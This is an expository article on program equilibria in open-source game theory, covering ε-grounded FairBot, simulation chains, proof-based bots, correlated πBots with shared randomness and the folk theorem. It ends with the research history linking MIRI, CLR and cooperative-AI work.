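1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

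With ε = 0.01, that makes an average of 100 runs for each player's program, or 99 counting only the simulations. About 5% of chains exceed 300 runs, but only about 0.004% exceed 1,000.

The players don't need to use the same ε. If one uses 0.01 and the other 0.05, the chain still ends and both cooperate. One player can even submit plain Copycat, since the chain ends as long as one of the programs flips a coin. If that program uses ε = 0.01, the chain takes about 200 runs on average, because only every second run can end it.

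### Whether defecting pays

Suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1 submits some program that cooperates with it with probability x. Player 2's program runs player 1's program on exactly the input that it receives in the real game, so the simulated run also cooperates with probability x. Player 2's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Player 1 receives 3 whenever player 2 cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating itself, so its average payoff is

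3(ε + (1 − ε)x) − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

Player 1 gets 3ε if it always defects (x = 0) and 2 if it always cooperates (x = 1). Intermediate values of x give payoffs in between, so cooperating is a best response whenever 3ε ≤ 2, or ε ≤ 2/3. Two ε-grounded FairBots then form a program equilibrium. Defecting would give player 1 only 0.03 with ε = 0.01, but with ε = 0.8 it would give 2.4, and the two programs would no longer form an equilibrium.

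The calculation uses only how often player 1's program cooperates, so it covers any program player 1 could submit, including a neural network. How the code is written, including its spacing and programming language, makes no difference.

FairBot in the version of Barasz and colleagues is unexploitable, and the ε-grounded FairBot is not quite. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε, which costs it ε on average and gives DefectBot 3ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations:

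| ε | Average runs per player, two copies | Its payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | -0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | -0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | -0.001 | 0.003 |

Two copies always cooperate, so the size of ε doesn't affect their payoffs. A player who expects few defectors and pays a lot for computing time can therefore choose a fairly large ε.

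### Shortening the chain

Filan found this somewhat wasteful. Two FairBots that search for proofs need only the time it takes to find one proof, whereas two ε-grounded FairBots keep simulating each other without learning anything until a coin flip ends the chain. If each run means running a large neural network, 100 runs take a lot of compute.

Oesterheld agreed, but thought that the programs could often skip the work. A compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for a machine, recognises certain patterns and simplifies them. If it recognised two ε-grounded FairBots, it could draw the length of the chain at random and work out what happens at each step. It wouldn't need the length here, because the last run cooperates and the others copy it, so it could just return "cooperate". Filan remarked that such a compiler would be checking for proofs. Oesterheld accepted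 this but said that it would only look for a few specific kinds and would leave everything else to simulation.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid nested simulations by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't exploit a program it expects to cooperate. In the first test, the program runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. This is quick, but the opponent can see which program it is playing. If it cooperates only with programs that ignore their opponent's code, it passes the test, then defects in the actual game and gets a payoff of 3.

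The second test copies the opponent's code, replaces any step that would run the testing program with "cooperate", and checks whether the edited code can still defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes because, after the edit, it cooperates whichever way its coin falls. But two copies of the testing program defect against each other. Neither runs its opponent, so the edit changes nothing and the test is inconclusive.

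Simulation can also fail when programs have time limits. The post describes a program that runs its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, the chain of simulations may well take longer than that. The time-limited program then defects, although it would have cooperated if it had got an answer in time, and the ε-grounded FairBot will probably copy a defection. Howard's programs with time limits failed in the same way. A larger ε makes this less likely, but the person choosing ε may not know the opponent's limit.

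### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round, when there is no previous move to copy, and copying the opponent's simulated move corresponds to every later round.

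Oesterheld extended this to other two-player games and other strategies. Let π be a strategy for a repeated game that consists of an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. The corresponding program is:

```
ε-grounded πBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        play π's opening move
    otherwise:
        run opponent on my code
        play π's reply to the result
```

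*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes two such programs as simulating a repeated game when they meet. The last run in the chain plays an opening move, as in round 1. The run that called it replies to this move, as in round 2. If the chain has N runs, the first program's real action is the move it would have made in round N. The chance that the chain has N runs is ε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹, which is also the chance that a repeated game ends in round N if it has a probability ε of ending after each round.

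A chain with one run per round is enough because each strategy depends only on the opponent's previous move. Player 1's move in round 10 depends on player 2's move in round 9, which depends on player 1's move in round 8, and so on. The other moves in those rounds don't affect the result.

If tit for tat starts by defecting, the corresponding program defects with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Two of these programs always defect against each other, because the defection in the last simulation is copied back up the chain. To get cooperation, the programmer has to make it the move played with probability ε. Similarly, DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself because it searches for a proof of cooperation, while CUPOD(k) searches for a proof of defection and defects against itself.

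A program also has the weaknesses of the strategy it is built from. We can measure exploitability by how far the opponent's payoff can exceed the strategy's own. Tit for tat falls behind only when it cooperates and the opponent defects, and it can't fall further behind until a round in which it defects and the opponent cooperates has closed the gap. Against an opponent that always defects, it gets -1 in the first round while the opponent gets 3, and both get 0 from then on. The gap of 4, spread over an average of 1/ε rounds, is 4ε per round. The ε-grounded FairBot gets -ε against DefectBot, which gets 3ε, so the gap is again 4ε. Oesterheld told Filan that his paper proves in general that a strategy for the repeated game and the program built from it are equally exploitable.

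In games with degrees of cooperation, a program has more options. Filan suggested that if the opponent doesn't play its part in a good equilibrium, the program could punish it or play something that guarantees itself an acceptable payoff whatever the opponent does. Oesterheld added that the program could be slightly more cooperative than the opponent, in the hope of leading both towards a better outcome.

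For example, suppose each player can give the other anything from 0 to 10 units, and each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. A strategy could open by giving 1 and then always give one more than the opponent last gave, up to 10. If two programs use this strategy with ε = 0.01, each gives 10 units whenever its chain has at least 10 runs, which happens about 91% of the time. But an opponent that always gives 9 receives 10 nearly every time while giving one unit less, so two of these programs aren't in equilibrium. Oesterheld was unsure what such generous strategies would lead to, and guessed that punishment alone is enough to characterise which equilibria are possible.

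The two players' chains in this example can also have different lengths, so one player may give 10 units while the other gives 4. Later work prevents such mismatches with shared randomness, a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read.

Only some repeated-game strategies fit this construction, because a πBot has only the result of one simulation. "Win-stay, lose-switch" repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last moves. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it depends on the whole history.

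### Should a program cooperate with CooperateBot?

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this, and Filan also thought it was a sad result. Oesterheld replied that it isn't obviously sad, and that it is hard to fix anyway.

He compared two opponents. One is a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it, and nobody has a reason to cooperate with a rock. The other is a CooperateBot submitted by someone who has thought hard about program games. That person may have picked it at random from a whole series of programs:

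- Level 0 is CooperateBot.
- Level 1 runs its opponent on the code of level 0 and copies the result.
- Level 2 runs its opponent on the code of level 1 and copies the result, and so on without end.

CooperateBot's code doesn't include this random choice, so a program that receives the code as input can't tell whether it is playing the real game or is inside a simulation run by level 1, which will copy whatever it does. Defecting gains the program 1 if the game is real, but loses it 3 if it is being simulated, because the real opponent will then defect.

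If the author picks level n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ and ε = 0.01, the opponent is level 0 in 1% of games and level 1 in 0.99%. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains an average of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 from level 0 opponents and loses 0.0099 × 3, or about 0.03, from level 1 opponents. The same trade-off holds at every other level. Cooperating with all of them earns 2 and defecting against all of them earns 3ε, exactly as against the ε-grounded FairBot. The only difference is that the author makes the random choice before submitting a program, instead of leaving it to the program.

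The series has to continue past level 1. If the author chose only between levels 0 and 1, with equal probability, a program could cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against level 1. It would get 2 in half the games and 3 in the other half, an average of 2.5, which is more than it would get by always cooperating.

This argument also requires that a program can't tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik (2024) describes a setting in which it can. A computer simulates two AI agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the real agents watch before they choose. They can then follow rules such as "cooperate if my opponent cooperated in the simulation", but mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, because agents who have watched a simulation know they are outside it.

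Filan objected that most things in the world aren't agents. If a program had to treat his water bottle as a possible test, it would also have to consider what else the bottle could have done if physics were different. Oesterheld answered that it depends on whether anybody is likely to be simulating what the program does with the bottle, and usually nobody is. Filan pointed out that people do design bottles by thinking about how others will use them, though they don't build bottles that respond to their users.

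Whether to defect against CooperateBot therefore depends on the share p of encounters with it that are tests, in which a real opponent will copy the result. Defecting loses 3 in a test and gains 1 in any other encounter, so it is better on average only if p is less than 1/4. The value of p is almost 1/2 in Oesterheld's series with ε = 0.01 and practically 0 for the rock or the bottle.

In a real tournament it is probably low as well. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs entered don't work, and he thought an entrant should mostly try to exploit CooperateBots. If the organisers revealed who had written each program, an entrant could be more careful with authors who had published on the subject. Filan worried about building this kind of judgment into a program, because two people might write the check differently and one might get it wrong. The check would also make the program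 harder for others to prove things about, though that matters less if they simulate it.

Oesterheld also pointed out that tit for tat cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, yet people consider it reasonable. He acknowledged a limit to this comparison. A player in a repeated game can defect in, say, round 20 to see whether the opponent responds, but a program game allows only one action, so a player can't test the opponent this way.

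### Finding out whether an opponent would still cooperate

To exploit CooperateBot in a principled way, a program would need to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. PrudentBot instead checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. Filan called this the wrong counterfactual, since DefectBot is a different program from PrudentBot.

A program that uses proofs could first search for a proof that "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" and defect if it finds one. Otherwise, it would look for a reason to cooperate. This works against CooperateBot, and Filan and Oesterheld at first thought that such a program would also cooperate with its copy. Oesterheld then noticed that to prove the program will cooperate, an opponent has to prove that the program's first search fails, and a proof system can't prove that a search through its own proofs will fail.

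A reader's comment on *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post about a program of this type, gives an example. If the program's first search uses PA and its opponent is a FairBot that also uses PA, both defect. FairBot can't prove that the program gets past its first search, so it never proves that the program cooperates. PrudentBot avoids the same problem by using PA+1 for its check on DefectBot, but then the players have to coordinate somewhat on which proof systems they use.

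With simulation, it isn't clear what the question means. Running the opponent on "a version of me that defects" means running it on some other program, and the opponent may respond to the difference in the code. Oesterheld thought the question would make more sense in a game where programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. One could then replace every call to a program with a fixed action and see what the opponent does. In the ordinary program game, an ε-grounded FairBot could first check whether the opponent ever looks at the other program, and defect if it doesn't. Oesterheld considered such checks useful for winning tournaments but unsatisfying as a solution.

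### Playing against programs that search for proofs

Two people who want robust cooperation might write different programs, one that simulates its opponent and one that searches for proofs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) asks whether these programs would cooperate with each other. Oesterheld ignores limits on proof length, so the note's version of DUPOC is the original FairBot.

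FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot do cooperate. Let A be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If A is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot. It either cooperates outright or runs FairBot and copies its cooperation. FairBot uses no randomness, so it does the same in the simulation as in the real game.
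3. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so PA proves them. Together they give □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.

FairBot therefore finds a proof of A and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the statement it has to prove is step 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, and that follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code.

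PA doesn't include coin flips, so the note treats the ε-grounded FairBot as a deterministic program that receives an endless string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. The proofs then need only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't.

PrudentBot needs a small change. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The original PrudentBot would therefore defect against it. Oesterheld replaces the requirement with a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. With ε = 0.01, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 cooperates, while one with θ = 0.995 defects and gets only 0.03 on average. (One proposition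 in the note counts the borderline case θ = 1 − ε as defection, but its proof and the note's main theorem correctly count it as cooperation.)

With this change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. Each pair is also a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3, because no program can get more than 2 against any of the four. CliqueBot defects against all of them because their code differs from its own, and they defect in response, except when the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally.

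Oesterheld calls these results reassuring because the programs still cooperate when their opponent uses a different method, as well as when its code is written differently. This is a stronger robustness than any of the programs had shown against its own copies. The results are less complete for programs that can actually run, especially PrudentBot, whose behaviour depends heavily on which proofs it searches. They are also specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld notes that none of these approaches is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

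## Simulation with three or more players

The ε-grounded FairBot runs one simulation, which is enough against one opponent. With two opponents, a program would naturally simulate both. Each of these runs then starts two more with probability 1 − ε. If ε is below 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than the coin flips end them, and the program halts with probability only ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, it halts in about 1% of games and never reaches an action in the rest.

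Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer fix this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which they presented at the AI conference AAAI. Cooper began the work at CLR, and Conitzer is Oesterheld's doctoral supervisor.

### Finding out who defected first

It is sometimes enough for a program to simulate one opponent, chosen at random. For example, in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and a defector keeps 2. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two at random and copies its move. If player 1 always defects, each of the others defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each of the others who defects, so it has no net expected gain from defecting if ε is at most 1/3.

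The punishment in this game hits everyone, so nobody needs to know who started. Cooper and colleagues give an example where the programs do need to know:

- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing.
- Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect, or punish player 2 or player 3, which moves 3 from that player to the other.

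If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2 gains an extra 5 by defecting. Player 3 can take back 3 of this by defecting too, and player 1 can take back another 3 by punishing player 2, so both responses are needed to make player 2's defection unprofitable.

Suppose player 2 always defects, player 3's program almost always detects this and defects in response, and player 1's program simulates each of them about half the time. Player 1's program finds a defection whichever of the two it simulates, and it can't distinguish the original defection from the retaliation. If it punishes the player it simulated, it punishes players 2 and 3 about equally often, so the punishments cancel out and player 2 keeps a gain of about 2. Simulating player 2 more often would help deter player 2 but make defecting safer for player 3, and no division of the simulations deters both.

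### A shared list of random numbers

The solution is to make all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives, as an extra input, the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. It makes no other random choices, so its action depends only on its inputs. The program that uses this shared randomness is the correlated πBot, where π is again a strategy for a repeated game:

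```
correlated πBot(all programs, list):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for round = 1 to T:
        run every program, including this one, on the list
            without its first (T + 1 − round) numbers
        record their actions
    play π's move after the recorded rounds
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3.

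1. The program removes three numbers and runs every program on the rest. This list starts with 0.04, so they all play their opening moves without simulating anyone. These moves are round 1.
2. It removes only two numbers, so the list starts 0.81, 0.04. Every program now simulates round 1 and replies to it. These replies are round 2.
3. It removes one number and gets round 3 in the same way.
4. It replies to the three recorded rounds. Its real action is therefore its move in round 4.

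The other players' programs have the same list, so their real actions are also their moves in round 4. Every simulation receives a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process has to end. A program can't determine from a list starting 0.81, 0.04 whether it is in a simulation, because a real game could start with the same numbers.

As with the original πBot, the real action corresponds to the last round of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's average payoff is ε times its expected total in that repeated game. This holds even if one player submits a completely different program, as long as the programs still halt, so any gain from switching programs is also a gain from switching strategies in the repeated game.

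The original πBot can use only its opponent's last move, while this one can use everyone's moves from every earlier round, so it can play grim trigger. In the three-player example, players 2 and 3 can cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, while player 1 punishes whoever defected first. A defector gains an extra 5 in one round but then gets 5 instead of 6 in every later round. On average (1 − ε)/ε rounds follow, so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/6.

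The program as written repeats a huge amount of work, because every simulation starts its own simulations of all the earlier rounds. With three players and T = 10, one program starts more than a million simulations, but only 30 are distinct. For small ε, the average running time is infinite, even though the program halts with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite. If π is quick to compute, the average then grows only as a power of 1/ε.

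Programs may also have private random numbers, which other programs can't predict. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the correlated πBot records a special mark instead of an action, and π can punish that player. The bot checks only whether the program reads the numbers, because no general method can determine whether they affect its output.

### The folk theorem with shared randomness

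With shared randomness, correlated πBots can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its punishment payoff, provided ε is small enough. More payoffs are feasible here than in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, where the players randomise independently. In the earlier example of two people planning an evening, both can submit programs that choose one place in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Both programs are always in the same round, so the people always meet. With ε = 0.01, they go to the first place 50.25% of the time.

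Oesterheld told Filan that he had very mixed feelings about such theorems, although game theorists often welcome them. They allow many outcomes that are barely better for a player than being punished by everyone else. He saw one possible advantage in shared randomness, which makes every average of two reachable outcomes reachable too. Players might find it easier to agree on an outcome within a connected range than on one of a few isolated points.

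### Three pirates without a shared list

In another example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves nothing for those who cooperate. The gold is only enough for two defectors, and lower-numbered pirates go first. A pirate can also offer 1 gold piece for a lawyer. One pirate doing this can't stop a defector, but if two do, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

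With shared randomness, the pirates can cooperate until someone deviates and then hire lawyers. Pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting and loses 1 in every later round, so all three cooperate in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/5.

Without a shared list, each program can use its own private list and pass it to the programs it simulates, as the uncorrelated πBot does. It halts just as reliably, but each player's program simulates a different repeated game. Oesterheld described to Filan how two players might try to punish a third, Alice. In one player's simulation, both have caught Alice and are punishing her together, while in the other's, everyone is still cooperating, so only one of them punishes her in the real game.

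Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that looks at the number right after the first one below ε. It defects if that number is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise. The number is the same in every round that pirate 2's program simulates, because the simulations only remove numbers that come before the small one. Pirate 2's program therefore finds pirate 1 defecting in every simulated round or in none, and simulating more rounds reveals nothing new. Pirate 2's and pirate 3's programs each find defection with probability 3/4, but their results are independent of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does.

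If the other two pirates respond by hiring lawyers, they both hire one with probability 9/16, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates, for an average of 13. Its overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. So the pirates can't sustain full cooperation with uncorrelated πBots.

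Rare defections are especially hard to punish jointly. If pirate 1 defects 10% of the time, both others detect it only 1% of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.39 against lawyers. Responding by defecting would deter these rare defections, because one pirate can defect alone, but this response fails against the program that defects three-quarters of the time.

### When punishers don't need to coordinate

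The folk theorem still holds without shared randomness if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. The average payoff is then the same whether two punishments happen together or in separate games. The players must still be able to reach the payoffs they want by randomising independently.

The game in which player 1 has to find the first defector is additively separable. If player 2 defects with probability q, each of the others detects it with probability at least q(1 − ε) and takes back 3. Player 2 gains at most 5q − 6q(1 − ε), which is not positive if ε is at most 1/6, the same limit as with shared randomness. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is also additively separable, since a player's payoff is what it receives minus what it gives. The pirates' game is not additively separable, because the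 effect of one lawyer depends on whether there is a second.

### Simulationist programs

Other programs that simulate their opponents might do better without a shared list. To find out, Cooper and colleagues define a program as simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and only against each other or against programs that are themselves simulationist. The definition is recursive, and its base case is programs that ignore their opponents, such as DefectBot.

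Without the recursive part of the definition, a program could learn about its opponent's text indirectly. Suppose a test program cooperates only if the code it receives contains an extra space. A program whose opponent is the ε-grounded FairBot could run FairBot against this test program. FairBot usually runs the test program on FairBot's own code and copies the answer, so its action reveals whether its code contains the space. The recursive definition rules this out because the test program isn't simulationist.

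Some simulationist programs outperform the uncorrelated πBot. In a trust game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Suppose player 2 is greedy a quarter of the time, and player 1 is an uncorrelated πBot that keeps the money whenever it detects greed. Player 1 then keeps the money in about a quarter of games, but independently of whether player 2 would be greedy in those games. Player 2 averages $3 when the money is sent, so it averages 0.75 × $3 = $2.25 overall, more than the $2 it gets by always being fair.

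Player 1 can instead run player 2's program twice, with separate random numbers, and send the money only if that program is fair both times. If player 2 is greedy as often as before, it now earns only (9/16) × 3, or about 1.69, and it cannot earn more than 2 by being greedy at any other frequency. Player 2 can submit a program that is always fair and simulates nobody, so both runs halt.

Without shared randomness, no simulationist programs can make all three pirates cooperate in equilibrium, provided that nobody punishes by refusing to halt. Let the depth of a run be the number of simulations nested inside it, and let d be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three-quarters of the time.

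1. Pirate 1 can switch to a program that defects at depth d or more. The other programs can detect this only at depth d + 1 or more.
2. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. They must therefore use lawyers, which deters pirate 1 only if pirate 2's program reaches depth d + 1 at least three-quarters of the time.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect at depth d + 1 or more. To deter this, pirate 1's program would have to reach depth d + 2 at least three-quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of d.

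Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can sustain this outcome because they detect any deviation directly in the other programs' text. Programs that ignore the text are more robust, but without shared randomness they cannot sustain some equilibria.

### Should robustness be a solution concept?

A pair of CliqueBots and a pair of ε-grounded FairBots are both program equilibria. The definition does not favour the FairBots, even though they would still cooperate if one program's source code had an extra space. The game theorist at Oesterheld's poster found this strange, and Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that "robust program equilibrium" is not an equilibrium concept, despite its name.

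Researchers have used the word "robust" in several ways. Critch called his equilibria robust because they exist between many pairs of programs that follow a fairness principle and don't depend on testing whether two programs are equal. Oesterheld later showed that programs can also cooperate when one uses simulation and the other uses proofs. A third idea, behaviourism, requires a program to respond only to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written.

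Filan pointed out a difficulty with behaviourism. If two people write CliqueBot with the same instructions in a different order, each program cooperates only with its own text. The two programs behave differently, so a behaviourist program could treat them differently. Filan suggested comparing programs only by how they act towards impartial opponents, with "impartial" defined recursively from some simple program. Oesterheld replied that the definition of simulationist programs partly addresses this difficulty.

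Decision theory has a similar problem. One can make any theory look bad by imagining someone who punches its followers and pays everyone else $1 million. Most people agree that a fair test should depend on what an agent does, not on which theory it uses, but Oesterheld thought even this condition wasn't enough.

The game theorist's complaint is still justified. Unlike the informal idea of robustness, the simulationist definition is precise enough for proofs about what such programs can't achieve. But it classifies programs rather than equilibria, and it excludes FairBot, which reads its opponent's code to prove things about that opponent. It also doesn't settle how a program should respond to an opponent whose behaviour is only slightly different.

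### What the players must agree on beforehand

The correlated πBot was meant to remove the need for players to write identical code, but they still have to agree on several things. The exact match with a repeated game requires all players to use the same ε. If they choose different values, the theorem no longer determines their payoffs, although their programs still halt, at the latest when the list reaches a number below everyone's ε.

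The players also need the same source of random numbers. Filan observed that the world has many public sources and no obvious one to choose. If two players pick different ones, they are back in the uncorrelated case. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could put a random string of bits (a seed) in its program. The programs would combine the seeds and use the result to generate a common list of random numbers. If the others choose their seeds uniformly at random, no player can influence the combined seed. But the programs must be able to locate the seeds in each other's code, and a finite seed gives a list with a last possible round. A program that reached this round could not be in a simulation, so it could safely defect. Longer seeds should make the last round less profitable and harder to exploit, though nobody has worked out the details.

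The rule against private randomness is the hardest one to expect strangers to follow. Filan remarked that a player may reasonably think its private random numbers are its own business. If one program punishes another for using them, a third program has to recognise this as punishment, not a new deviation. Oesterheld agreed that the rule may be too strict for some games. Without the rule, a thief who chooses at random among 20 targets is hard to stop, but someone choosing a password has a good reason to keep the choice private.

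### Open questions

Nobody knows exactly which outcomes two simulationist programs can sustain without a shared list. The argument that rules out cooperation among the pirates doesn't rule out a two-player outcome if each player gets strictly more than its punishment payoff and no other behaviour, including a combination of rare deviations by both players, would leave both at least as well off. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might reach such outcomes, but they haven't proved that it works. It takes several samples of each early round and checks whether an apparent defector was only punishing someone else.

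There is also no proven folk theorem for Löbian programs with shared randomness. Oesterheld told Filan that he was fairly sure one holds and that a proof would probably combine proof search with a small chance of acting without it. Duclaux and colleagues don't address the question. They consider only two-player games, and they leave out simulation because naive versions of it can run forever.

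## The route from MIRI to the Center on Long-Term Risk and cooperative AI

While working on program games, Critch moved from MIRI to the University of California, Berkeley, and Oesterheld moved from CLR to Carnegie Mellon. The careers and citations only partly support the idea that the ideas passed in a single line from MIRI to CLR and then into academic research on cooperative AI. That field studies how AI systems, and people acting through them, can reach jointly better outcomes.

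### Critch's move to Berkeley

Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 2013 and later worked as an algorithmic stock trader in New York. He joined MIRI as a research fellow in 2015 to work on reasoning with limited computing power and on open-source game theory. The 2016 preprint on the bounded Löb theorem comes from this period.

In 2017 he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he worked full time until 2021, and the journal version of the theorem appeared during those years. By spring 2022 he was running Encultured AI, which he had cofounded, and spent about one day a week at the center. He still listed open-source game theory among his topics there, along with protocols for the joint ownership of AI systems and risks to society as a whole.

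In 2020 Critch and David Krueger wrote the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. On the AI Alignment Podcast, Critch discussed how mainstream computer scientists view the risk that AI poses to human survival, and why the field needs more accurate terms. He has said he worked on the agenda because many researchers are shy about discussing extreme risks, so these risks get less attention than their importance warrants. If that changed, he might go back to thinking about the benefits of AI.

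### Oesterheld's move to Carnegie Mellon

Oesterheld was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), then called the Foundational Research Institute, from 2016 until 2018, according to CLR's *Team* page. The journal *Theory and Decision* published his article on the ε-grounded FairBot in November 2018.

The institute dates from 2013. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page, it began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, and it focuses on the worst outcomes advanced AI could cause. It therefore studied conflict between AI systems in order to prevent wars and carried-out threats. MIRI studied FairBot for a different reason, as LaVictoire valued modal agents as a simple setting for decision theory.

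Oesterheld then began a doctorate in computer science with Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon. When Filan introduced him on AXRP (2023), he was also assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). Conitzer directs the lab and, according to Carnegie Mellon University, also heads technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Oesterheld stayed involved with CLR as an adviser and a mentor to its summer fellows. Emery Cooper, who coauthored his work on simulation with three or more players, was one of those fellows in 2020.

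He has since finished his doctorate and left the lab. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to an AI safety fellowship. He works there on helping AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, including questions in decision theory.

### What CLR wanted from program games

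*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out CLR's interest in the subject at length. This research agenda first appeared under the name of CLR's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, as the post *EAF Research agenda* shows. Jesse Clifton later became CLR's executive director and led its group on the causes of conflict. An earlier version of CLR's *Team* page describes him as a doctoral student in statistics who specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

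The agenda is about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems, or between people using them. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could happen even if the AI systems had no goals of their own, because people using powerful but narrow tools could also fail to cooperate in these ways.

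Clifton started with a question from international relations, which is why rational opponents would ever fight a war that harms both of them. The political scientist James Fearon had defended three explanations in 1995. The opponents may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

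An example that Clifton takes from the political scientist Robert Powell shows why indivisible stakes are the weakest of these explanations. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 10 to each. In a war, country 1 would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 2. War is then worth 6 − 2 = 4 on average to country 1 and 4 − 2 = 2 to country 2. If both countries trust a computer simulation that gives the same odds, they can instead run it once and award the whole territory to the simulated winner. Country 1 then gets 6 on average and country 2 gets 4, so each gets 2 more than from war without dividing the territory.

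This works only if the loser accepts the result. If country 1 loses the simulation, it gets 0 by surrendering the territory, but a real war would still be worth 4 to it. Country 2 has the same problem, since a war would be worth 2 to it. Both countries would agree to the simulation beforehand, but the loser would want to break the agreement. They also have to agree on the odds, which is hard if each has military secrets. Clifton therefore considered commitment problems and private information the more plausible explanations for war.

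Clifton expected that AI systems might be able to make more credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model each other in more detail. If each country delegated its decision to a program that the other could read, each could check in advance that the other's program would surrender after losing the simulation. Program games describe the simplest version of this situation, and Clifton presented them as a model of how advanced AI systems might interact when they are transparent to each other.

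Clifton gave CliqueBot as the example and considered the theory in its infancy. Most results covered two players who meet once, so one open question was how to construct cooperative programs automatically for other games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer later partly answered this with programs that turn strategies for a repeated game into cooperation among any number of players. Clifton also asked when players would agree to an open-source interaction, and what they could achieve if each saw only part of the other's code.

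Even an agent that can read all of another's code may not be able to tell what the other will do. Clifton imagines two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program but can't verify that the other's arm will press the button the program selects, so a robot could show its opponent FairBot's code and then defect. Clifton suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else, might help with such problems. Program games rule this problem out by definition, because the submitted program is the one that acts.

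### Transparency also helps threats

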